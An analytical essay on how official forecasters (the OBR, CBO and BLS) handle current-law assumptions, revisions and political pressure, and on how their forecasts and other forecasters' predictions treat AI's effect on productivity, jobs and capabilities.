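The current-law rule keeps forecasters out of politics. Robert Chote, the OBR's first chair, told the Treasury Committee in February 2026 that Parliament asks for a forecast based on current government policy, not the most likely outcome. Governments later raise their spending plans, so the OBR tends to underestimate borrowing over five years. Chote called this "a feature and not a bug". Richard Hughes, who succeeded Chote, said that departmental spending had recently accounted for all of the borrowing error in the forecast's fourth and fifth years, because other errors roughly offset each other.

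Governments can exploit the rule. Official British policy is to raise fuel duty in line with inflation, but governments never do so. The OBR still has to count the revenue in its central forecast, though it also shows what happens without the increase. A chancellor can therefore meet a borrowing target partly with money that nobody expects to collect. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee found a similar flaw in the government's debt target (*Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*, 2026). Debt must be falling by the third year of a rolling forecast, so the government can meet the target with promises it never keeps.

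The OBR recently gained an explicit right to replace departmental spending plans with its own estimates. Hughes expects this to improve the later years of the forecast. Chote warned that predicting what future governments will do would draw the OBR into politics. That risk seems small for spending plans that governments nearly always exceed, but greater for a contested tax.

### Publishing one central path

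A single forecast gives all sides the same figure to argue from. *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, a commentary on American budget estimates, reports that staff at CBO and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation fear that lawmakers would cherry-pick from a range. It argues that politicians already cherry-pick estimates from think tanks and the White House.

A single projection can also hide how much a small error in productivity growth affects the budget. In 2018 CBO projected that the economy would grow by an average of 2.0 percent a year through 2024, but it grew by 2.5 percent a year despite the pandemic. Productivity growth was 0.28 percentage points higher than projected. According to CBO's 2018 workbook, an extra 0.25 percentage points of productivity growth would raise revenue by $818 billion over ten years, more than half the estimated $1.4 trillion cost of the 2017 tax cuts.

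In Britain, attention focuses on "headroom", the margin by which the OBR expects the government to meet its fiscal rules. The OBR also publishes probabilities, but Hughes said that ministers treat the forecast as a pass or a fail. The OBR told the Treasury Committee in December 2025 that forecast borrowing changes by an average of £21 billion between six-monthly forecasts, before counting any new policies. That is almost as large as the £22 billion of headroom it forecast in November 2025. With so little room, each revision is politically damaging.

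### Waiting for convincing evidence

BLS regards adjustments without supporting data as "highly speculative", so it assumes that progress will match historical experience unless it has convincing evidence about a new technology. This caution worked for truck drivers. But BLS requires such evidence only for departures from the historical pace, not for the assumption that the pace will continue. Since a break from that pace produces little data at first, BLS is likely to recognize it late.

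The OBR adjusts its forecast for a government policy's effect on the economy's productive capacity only if that effect would change GDP by at least 0.1 percent, about £3.5 billion, after five years. Of 19 policies it had previously counted, only six met this threshold. There is a good reason to filter such claims. In Chote's ten years as chair, the Treasury regularly brought papers on the benefits of proposed measures, but he could not recall one in which it admitted that an earlier policy had disappointed. But a five-year test leaves out gradual changes. David Miles of the OBR gave the example of a trade deal with India, which will probably pass the threshold only after the forecast ends.

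### Outside opinion and infrequent revision

Both budget offices compare their views with those of outsiders. *Transparency at CBO* (2026) describes how CBO compares its forecasts with those of private forecasters and other agencies, and consults a panel of economic advisers. The OBR consulted academics, City economists, think tanks and the Treasury before its 2025 productivity downgrade. These checks can catch an agency's own mistakes but not those that everyone shares, such as the failure to foresee changes in American productivity growth. Outside opinion might have helped the OBR sooner, because the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had already lowered their productivity forecasts.

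The OBR now settles its productivity assumption in the summer so that the figure doesn't move while the government is preparing a budget. Miles said that a cut in 2023 or 2024 would have been "trigger-happy", because the pandemic and the energy crisis were still distorting the data. If a correction is needed, it grows while the OBR waits.

### Tests for slow revision

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test that uses successive forecasts of the same event, such as the 2006, 2007 and 2008 forecasts of growth in 2010. If each forecast uses all available information, nobody can predict the next revision from the last one, because a forecaster who expected to cut the figure next year would cut it now. Nordhaus found that one revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters absorbed news too slowly.

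Suppose a forecaster closes only a share, k, of the gap between the old forecast and the best current estimate. Then:

this revision = (1 − k) × last revision + k × change in the best estimate

If new evidence justifies cutting a forecast from 2 to 1 percent and k is 0.5, the forecaster closes half the remaining gap at each revision, cutting by 0.5 percentage points, then 0.25, then 0.125. A later test compares each revision with the error that remains. In this example, the first cut leaves the forecast 0.5 points too high.

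*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) applied the later test to CBO's growth forecasts from 1976 to 2019. It found no clear sign that CBO revised its forecasts too slowly up to three years ahead, but found that CBO overreacted at four and five years. When CBO raised a forecast by 1 point, actual growth tended to end up about 1.5 points further below the new forecast. CBO's forecasts three years ahead also gave almost no indication of which years would have high growth.

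These results give no support to the general claim that CBO revises its growth forecasts too slowly, but they don't settle whether it was slow to recognize changes in the productivity trend. The test covers growth in single years, which depends heavily on recessions and recoveries. After the 2007–09 recession, for example, CBO expected several years of unusually fast growth that never came. The sample also contains only about nine separate five-year periods.

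The evidence is stronger for interest rates, where the slow forecasters were mostly private. Farmer and colleagues found that, in a survey of professional forecasters from 1981 to 2019, forecasts of the three-month Treasury rate one year ahead were on average 0.7 percentage points too high. For forecasts three quarters ahead, revisions should have been about 60 percent larger. No government budget depended on these forecasters' figures, so slow revision can occur without official rules.

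Farmer and colleagues attribute such errors to slow learning. They simulated forecasters who update their beliefs correctly but do not know how much of each change in GDP is permanent. Quarterly data contain so little information about this that more than 40 years of data barely changed their beliefs. The simulated forecasts had many of the same faults as CBO's. But the researchers chose the starting beliefs to reproduce those faults, so the simulation shows only that rational learning could have caused them.

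The OBR's repeated downward revisions to its productivity forecasts are a clearer case. Miles blamed a series of large negative shocks. That explains why productivity fell short of the forecasts, but not why the OBR kept expecting productivity growth to recover so strongly.

### Political optimism

Governments have a reason to prefer high growth forecasts, which make tax rises and spending cuts look less necessary. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) found that official forecasts in 33 countries overestimated growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 two years ahead and 1.8 three years ahead. They also overestimated the budget balance by 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5 percent of GDP over the same horizons. When growth fell short by 1 point, the budget balance typically fell short by about half a point, so optimism about growth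 could explain more than half of the three-year budget error.

Part of this error may be bad luck, because the data come mostly from after 1999 and include the 2008 financial crisis. Comparisons between countries are better evidence of political bias. The euro area's rules limit budget deficits to 3 percent of GDP, and Frankel found that countries subject to this limit made even more optimistic forecasts than the others, especially during booms. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries whose deficits exceeded the limit kept forecasting that they would soon meet it. Chile insulates its forecasts from political pressure, and its one-year-ahead forecasts underestimated growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

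Political optimism adds to the error when growth slows and forecasters still expect the old trend. When growth speeds up, optimism should reduce the error, though apparently not always enough to prevent underestimates. Frankel cites Auerbach's finding that the White House budget office overestimated revenue from 1986 to 1993 but underestimated it from 1993 to 1999, a period that included the start of the productivity boom.

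### Pressure on the OBR in autumn 2025

Stewart (2025) reported in September, in *Treasury pressing OBR over growth plan amid tension over downgrade*, that Treasury policymakers were frustrated by the timing of the OBR's expected cut to its productivity forecast and were pressing the OBR to count the benefits of the government's growth plans. Prime Minister Keir Starmer later said he was "bemused" by the timing, according to City AM's *OBR chief hits out at ‘misconceptions’ in Treasury briefings*. But IPPR noted that many economists were urging the OBR to make a cut.

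Some press reports suggested that the OBR had given in to the government by changing the dates it used to measure market interest rates and by finding extra money at the last minute. Miles denied both claims before the Treasury Committee and said the OBR had chosen the dates in July. The OBR also took the unusual step of publishing its preliminary forecasts, which showed expected headroom rising gradually from slightly below zero to £4.2 billion by the end of October, before any new measures.

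The pressure does not appear to have changed the productivity forecast. The OBR reached a preliminary judgment in August and kept it. The budget then raised taxes by £26 billion, according to the BBC's *Reeves did not mislead on challenges facing UK ahead of Budget*. It is harder to know whether the prospect of such a dispute had discouraged the OBR from cutting the forecast earlier. Andy King, a former member of the OBR's committee, said in City AM's *Ex-OBR chiefs* that there was "no good time" for a downgrade. Hughes resigned after the budget because the OBR had accidentally published its forecast early, not because of the productivity dispute.

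### The defense of a cautious baseline

A baseline must be neutral, or one party will see it as a tool of the other. It must also be stable and easy to explain, so that legislators can tell what a new bill changes. Credibility also has financial value. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites evidence that independent fiscal institutions reduce governments' borrowing costs. Finally, most predicted technological revolutions arrive late or not at all, so an agency that had accepted each prediction would have projected far too much nuclear power and far too few truck drivers.

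Forecasters who do not have to assume current law provide a test of this defense. The table shows root mean square errors, in percentage points, from CBO's comparison of its own five-year forecasts with the Blue Chip average of private forecasts and with those of presidential administrations.

| Five-year forecast | CBO | Blue Chip | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output growth | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
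| Unemployment rate | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Private forecasters have nearly the same record as CBO, which suggests that official rules did not cause most of CBO's errors. Matching them is respectable, because an average of many forecasts is often more accurate than a single one. But CBO consults outside economists and private forecasters can read CBO's reports, so they may share errors that more independent forecasters would have avoided.

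The table also covers only broad economic variables, most of which depend only loosely on any one law. It gives little evidence about quantities that laws affect directly, such as budget deficits or the construction of subsidized solar plants. The current-law rule can cause large errors in forecasts of these quantities, as it did in the OBR's borrowing forecasts.

Independence appears to help more with short forecasts than with long ones. Hughes told the Treasury Committee that the OBR's forecasts had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's earlier ones for the first three years ahead, but less accurate for years four and five. The comparison is harsh because the OBR faced larger shocks, but Hughes also attributed the errors in the later years to departmental spending and overestimated productivity. Chote saw no reason for the OBR to forecast the economy better than others,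 because everyone uses essentially the same public information.

### A conditional projection and the 2001 tax cuts

CBO's January 2001 surplus projection assumed current law, so the surplus would build up only if Congress did not spend it or return it through tax cuts. The White House claimed a surplus of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. Frankel calls that claim a major factor in persuading Congress to approve long-term tax cuts and spending increases. Supporters treated the surplus as money the government could count on.

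New laws caused most of the later swing to deficit, so the projection would have been wrong even with a perfect economic forecast. Frankel also attributes some of the optimism to a belief that the tax cuts would stimulate enough growth to raise revenue. A more careful reader would have subtracted the cost of the proposed tax cuts from the projected surplus, then asked how much would remain if growth or tax receipts fell short.

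## What official forecasts now assume about AI

CBO, the OBR and BLS now allow for AI in their long-range forecasts, and all three expect it to change the previous trend only slightly. The White House forecasts much faster growth but does not say how much of it depends on AI. American productivity has grown faster since 2022, but the evidence so far suggests that little of the increase is due to AI, so it may not be the start of a regime change.

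### Small additions by the budget offices

CBO's February 2026 outlook assumes that businesses will gradually use more generative AI. According to Third Way, a center-left think tank, CBO expects AI investment and wider use of AI to raise annual TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points over the next decade. The previous outlook had not highlighted generative AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the addition leaves output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI.

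The two figures are roughly consistent. An extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth in nonfarm businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the economy, would directly add about 0.75 percent to total output over ten years. The investment encouraged by that faster growth could plausibly account for the rest.

CBO accounts for AI by adjusting its 25-year average of TFP growth, so the average still determines most of the result. CBO (2026) lists AI among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028 and expects its effect to build as adoption spreads. This helps offset a smaller workforce. CBO now expects the population to grow by 0.3 percent a year, half the rate it projected a year earlier, which would leave 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans in 2035. CBO says it raised projected growth for 2026 but left later years, when AI should matter most, generally the same, although Third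 Way presents AI as a key reason for a higher growth forecast.

CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth. By CBO's rule of thumb, that would reduce deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, which is about two months of federal borrowing at the 2026 rate. CBO gives no range for the 0.1 points. It does give a range for growth in 2026, with a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome, but that range covers every source of error and doesn't show how much more or less AI might add by 2036. The speedup of the late 1990s added about 1.5 points to annual productivity growth, fifteen times what CBO assumes for AI.

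The OBR made a similar choice in November 2025. The 1.0 percent productivity growth it now assumes for Britain includes a small boost from AI by 2030, so without AI the OBR would have cut its forecast further. If AI adds less than expected, the OBR may overestimate productivity growth again.

### The White House's 3 percent

The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead*, a chapter of its April 2026 economic report, forecasts growth averaging 3.0 percent a year to 2036. The table compares the parts of that forecast with their past values. Figures are in percentage points a year, and the columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

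| | 1953–2019 | 2007–2019 | 2019 to mid-2025 | Forecast to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Participation, employment rate and working hours | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Output per hour, nonfarm businesses | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Adjustment for the rest of the economy | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Economic growth | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

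The adjustment is usually negative because national accounts assume that productivity does not grow in government and households.

Because the population is growing so slowly, the White House forecast depends almost entirely on productivity. Output per hour would have to grow one percentage point faster than the 1.9 percent a year it has averaged since 2019, which would make it about 12 percent higher in 2036 than if it kept growing at the recent rate. If productivity growth stayed at 1.9 percent, the White House's other assumptions would give economic growth of about 2 percent a year, close to CBO's 1.8 percent.

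The White House offers three reasons for the increase: deregulation, tax cuts that encourage investment, and AI, which it says is "widely expected to boost productivity growth". It gives no separate figure for AI in its discussion of productivity. If AI adds only about as much as CBO expects, deregulation and tax cuts must supply nearly nine-tenths of the extra percentage point. For AI to supply all of it, its effect would have to be roughly ten times what CBO expects. The White House points out that productivity has grown this fast over a long period before, most recently from 1948 to 1963. That shows such growth is possible, but those years followed a depression and a world war.

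In October 2026, CBO's director said that steadying the federal debt would require economic growth of 5 to 6 percent, and that it was "probably not plausible" that a strong economy alone could do it (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that 3 percent would be enough.

### How BLS handles AI

The newest BLS projections, published in August 2026 and covering 2025 to 2035, still assume that technology will advance as it has in the past. BLS explains in a technical note what would happen if it advanced faster. If AI raised productivity by the same percentage in every industry, the employment figures would not change, because the projections assume full employment. The same number of people would produce more.

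If AI instead raised productivity more in some industries than in others, the mix of jobs would shift. BLS says its methods could reflect this, but that it has no data on which to base the differences. It also says that if technology advanced much faster than it ever has, past relationships would probably no longer hold and the methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Because the projections assume full employment, they could not show AI causing mass unemployment even if BLS expected it.

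AI therefore enters the projections mainly through adjustments to individual occupations. According to slides BLS presented to the National Academies, its economists have used published scores of occupations' exposure to AI to decide which occupations to research. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* adds that the research now covers AI agents as well as language models, and that most of the expected changes are in computing, media, business administration and law.

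Insurance claims adjusters are a typical case. In its 2024–34 projections, BLS projected that their number would fall by 5.1 percent, from 356,100 to 337,900, because AI tools can estimate damage from photographs. But it raised the share of training specialists in the same projections because workers will need to learn to use AI. AI also helps radiologists work faster, but BLS projected that their number would grow by 2.7 percent because it expects demand for healthcare to outweigh that effect.

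The next table shows how the two latest sets differ.

| Projected change in employment over ten years | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −5.5% | −5% |
| Software developers | +16% | +10% |
| Office and administrative support, all occupations | −3.9% | −4.0% |
| Computer and mathematical, all occupations | +10.1% | +7.3% |
| Total employment | +3.1% | +3.5% |

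BLS made its largest change to the projection for software developers. It projected growth of 17.9 percent for 2023–33 and 16 percent in the next set, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, then cut the figure to 10 percent. The number of developers rose by 24,000 from 2024 to 2025, almost as fast as the old projection implied, so BLS seems to have changed its outlook without waiting for a bad year. But the reasons it gives in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* all concern rising demand for products such as AI software, robotics and computer security. BLS does not mention AI that writes code among them, although it does cite automation as a reason for the decline of computer programmers, a separate occupation.

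In customer service, by contrast, BLS had expected the number of representatives to fall from 2,814,000 in 2024 to 2,660,300 in 2034. According to BLS's *Customer Service Representatives*, the number was already down to 2,666,000 in 2025, so 96 percent of the decline projected for a decade appeared in the first year. BLS cautions that projections from different periods are not always comparable, and one year's change in a survey estimate can be partly noise. Still, the new projection starts from the lower 2025 figure and keeps almost the same rate of decline, with another 5 percent drop by 2035. BLS expects self-service systems and mobile apps to take over simple requests "gradually", while some companies keep staff for complicated ones.

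### The exposure categories

Alongside the new projections, BLS published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a separate ranking of occupations by their exposure to AI. The ranking combines five outside sources. Three are theoretical and estimate how far AI could help with an occupation's work. Two of these are based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The remaining two sources use records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

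BLS converts each source's scores to percentile ranks, so an occupation at 0.9 is more exposed than 90 percent of the others. It then takes the median of the theoretical ranks and the median of the observed ranks, and uses a clustering algorithm to sort the occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. It estimated about 5 percent of the scores because some sources do not cover every occupation.

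TechInformed, a technology news site, counts 206 occupations in the top exposure group. They include customer service representatives, whose employment BLS expects to decline, and web developers, whose employment it expects to grow by nearly 4 percent. BLS stresses that exposure is not a forecast of job losses, wages or adoption.

Ranks also cannot show whether AI as a whole is becoming more capable. If next year's systems could do twice as much of everyone's work, every occupation would keep its rank and its group. The theoretical scores are based on AI no better than what was available in mid-2023. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The observed scores are newer but may overrepresent early adopters.

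### Electricity for data centers

AI has had a more visible effect on projections of electricity demand, partly because data centers are large building projects with known power needs. In April 2025 the IEA projected that the world's data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024, or growth of roughly 15 percent a year. In its central case, growth then slows to about 5 percent a year, and use reaches around 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2035. Unlike CBO, the IEA published a wide range for AI's effect, from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours in 2035, depending on how fast companies adopt AI, how efficient the equipment becomes and how quickly grids can connect new sites.

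The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2025* also projects that computing will grow from about 8 percent of the electricity used in American commercial buildings in 2024 to 20 percent in 2050. The agency had overestimated total energy use for years, so higher demand is a change of direction in both the data and the forecast.

BLS has revised its own figures for the same reason. In its 2024–34 projections, it expected employment in utilities to grow by 4.9 percent. It now projects 9.8 percent, the fastest growth of any major sector, citing AI's power needs. For companies that run data centers and related services, projected growth rose from 20.3 to 25.1 percent. Together these revisions involve only a few tens of thousands of jobs, but they show that BLS will depart from its previous projections when the evidence is physical and easy to count.

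### Whether productivity has already shifted

Output per hour in the United States grew by 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI did not cause the increase, according to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026). Luck thinks companies kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and have since stopped, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

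Luck offers three pieces of evidence. First, slower growth in labor input is enough to account for the whole increase, while capital input, which large-scale use of AI should have raised, grew more slowly. Second, the extent of pandemic labor hoarding helps predict which industries had faster productivity growth, but none of six measures of AI exposure is a statistically significant predictor. Third, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates TFP adjusted for how intensively companies use their workers and machines, since a factory that runs its existing equipment harder produces more per hour without becoming more efficient. Adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by 2.5 percent.

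The gap between those two figures is striking, but a single year of adjusted TFP is weak evidence on its own. It includes any errors in measuring output, labor, capital or intensity of use. Later revisions can change the estimate, as they did for American productivity growth in 1996. Adjusted TFP also excludes gains from giving workers more equipment, one way AI could raise output per hour.

The White House reports that business investment in equipment rose by 9.5 percent during 2025, and that computers and communications equipment accounted for essentially all of the growth. Spending on data center buildings rose by 20.1 percent, but it made up only 0.13 percent of GDP and added about 0.03 percentage points to GDP growth. Building data centers raises GDP as soon as the work is done, but it is weak evidence that the companies that use AI have become more productive.

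Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reach much the same conclusion as Luck. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, is based mostly on analysis from June 2026. They find that AI adoption is growing quickly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They judge its effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate generative AI.

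Luck's criticism of CBO is less convincing. According to the Huxiu summary, CBO mistook the pandemic adjustment for a benefit of AI, which could add up to $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years. But CBO's allowance is for future AI adoption and is worth about $300 billion. Adding $2.2 trillion to borrowing would take a shortfall of about 0.7 percentage points a year, seven times what CBO attributes to AI.

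The usual test for a break in trend is also inconclusive. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.2 points around its trend, a rise of 1.1 points takes nearly five years to reach two standard errors, and the faster growth has lasted about four. The White House's forecast of an extra point would take about six years to test. CBO's extra 0.1 points would take almost 600, so productivity data alone will never confirm that assumption, though they could show within a decade that it was far too low.

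Employment data might show a change sooner, because AI should affect some occupations much more than others. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026) looks at 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. On net, the group lost only about 20,000 jobs, far fewer than customer service appears to have lost, so some of the others must have grown. Medical secretaries, for example, grew quickly. Many of the shrinking occupations are office jobs that older software was already reducing. Carollo and colleagues describe AI's labor market effects so far as small and somewhat mixed.

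## How well AI progress has been forecast, and which past errors carry over

CBO's small allowance for AI could prove too low if AI systems improve faster than it expects, if businesses adopt them faster, or if each use raises output by more. Past forecasts of these three factors have erred in different ways. Forecasts have mostly underestimated what AI can do, as solar forecasts underestimated how fast costs would fall. Forecasts of adoption have been both too slow and too fast. BLS underestimated the decline of film processing, while others expected self-driving trucks to replace drivers who are still at work. Effects on output and jobs have to be measured in noisy national totals, and CBO and the OBR took years to recognize changes in productivity growth.

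### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

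| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four surprises were all in the same direction, but they are not independent, because general advances in language models contributed to all of them. The Olympiad question was also about when AI would win gold. Questions about timing can be scored sooner when progress is fast, so early scores make forecasters look too cautious.

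The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The specialists were further off on both. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two naive models, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

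An earlier experiment, run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, had similar results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin and were still doing so in the second year, although machine learning researchers had improved by then.

People who followed AI closely made better forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the outcomes with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

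| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These errors don't lean strongly in either direction. Some respondents had an advantage, though, because a new OpenAI model raised the first two scores to 24 and 72 percent around the time of the survey.

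The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, it includes more than 300 specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025, the median specialist expected AI to solve 14 percent of a set of only 15 hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33 percent, or five problems, soon after the survey closed.

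The panel also forecast a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. This was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the median specialist expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May it had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

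Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

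Todd, who writes about AI and was on the panel, offers an explanation that also fits the OBR's forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speedup in AI progress would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so the forecasts were too low. Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

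Some forecasts of AI capabilities were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI taking over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent, a rate at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Elon Musk was much further off when he predicted in December 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

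### What government-backed documents have projected

Governments have mostly published scenarios of AI capabilities, not forecasts. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. According to the Indian newspaper The Northlines, the OECD considers all four plausible. They range from a plateau near current capabilities to systems that broadly surpass humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence, uses the same four scenarios.

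The UK government has published two sets of AI scenarios for 2030. The earlier report, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, describes five possible futures and stresses that they are "not predictions". The newer report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, groups five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. If progress has slowed, AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks.

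Nobody can yet score these documents the way the Forecasting Research Institute scored its tournament, because 2030 has not arrived and ranges this wide will probably contain the outcome. But the lowest path already looks doubtful. METR's measure doubled in spring 2026, and the best FrontierMath score more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September, so if progress stalls now, it will stall well above the level of early 2026.

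The safety report contains one figure that outsiders can check. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the report estimates that the complexity of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, METR's 1.5 hours in April 2026 would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, the same as the panel's forecast. AI had almost reached that level by May, so the official rate was also too slow. The report also records large advances since its first edition and attributes them more to new training methods than to larger models, so a projection based on model size alone would have missed much of that progress.

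### Adoption

In the 2010s many people expected self-driving vehicles to spread quickly, but at the end of 2024 these vehicles provided only 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips. The median LEAP specialist expects 7.3 percent in 2027 and 20 percent in 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland projects a lower share for 2027, 2.2 percent, because each new city brings new regulations and companies must build the vehicles. His forecast still doubles the share every year, which would bring it to 17.3 percent in 2030. The early forecasts may therefore have been wrong mainly about when fast growth would begin.

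AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and judged four wrong. Those four were Musk's and the predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary forecasts fail.

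Forecasts of AI companies' revenue, by contrast, have been too low. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of that year, but it reached $30.4 billion. Superforecasters then expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July. Use of AI at work also grew faster than most of the panel expected. But the companies themselves can be too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a report from October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

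The difference probably arises because an office worker can start using a chatbot on an existing computer, whereas a driverless taxi service needs new vehicles and permits. A single adoption rate for all of AI would be too low for some uses and too high for others.

### Output and jobs

Lichtenberg (2025), in *Federal Reserve economists aren't sold that AI will actually make workers more productive*, describes a Federal Reserve staff paper that compares generative AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised output per hour, but the boost to growth faded once everyone had one. The electric dynamo kept leading to new products and ways of working, and the microscope made research more productive. The economists expect AI to make a noteworthy contribution to productivity but are unsure how soon. Productivity booms from electricity and computers took decades to arrive because businesses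 first had to reorganize and invest in other equipment.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this link:

rise in output per hour ≈ rise in the share of hours that AI assists × gain in output during those hours

The same forecast of AI adoption can support very different growth forecasts, depending on how much AI raises output in the hours it assists. The median LEAP specialist expects generative AI to assist 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. The Federal Reserve paper cites a 14 percent gain among call center workers. If that gain applied to all the additional hours, output per hour would rise by 0.139 × 14, or about 1.9 percent. Over six years, that is 0.3 points a year, three times CBO's allowance. A gain of a little over 40 percent would add a full point a year, the increase in productivity growth that the White House forecasts from all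 causes.

Gains on single tasks may also overstate gains for a whole business. The Federal Reserve paper cites programmers who finished tasks 56 percent faster with AI. But a later study in *The Wire* found that coding agents produced more code without increasing the amount of finished software, because people still had to review the code.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about economic growth. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, above typical baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. If AI came to surpass humans at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected about 4 percent. They disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the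 economy, not about how fast AI would improve, so better forecasts of AI capabilities would not resolve most of their disagreement.

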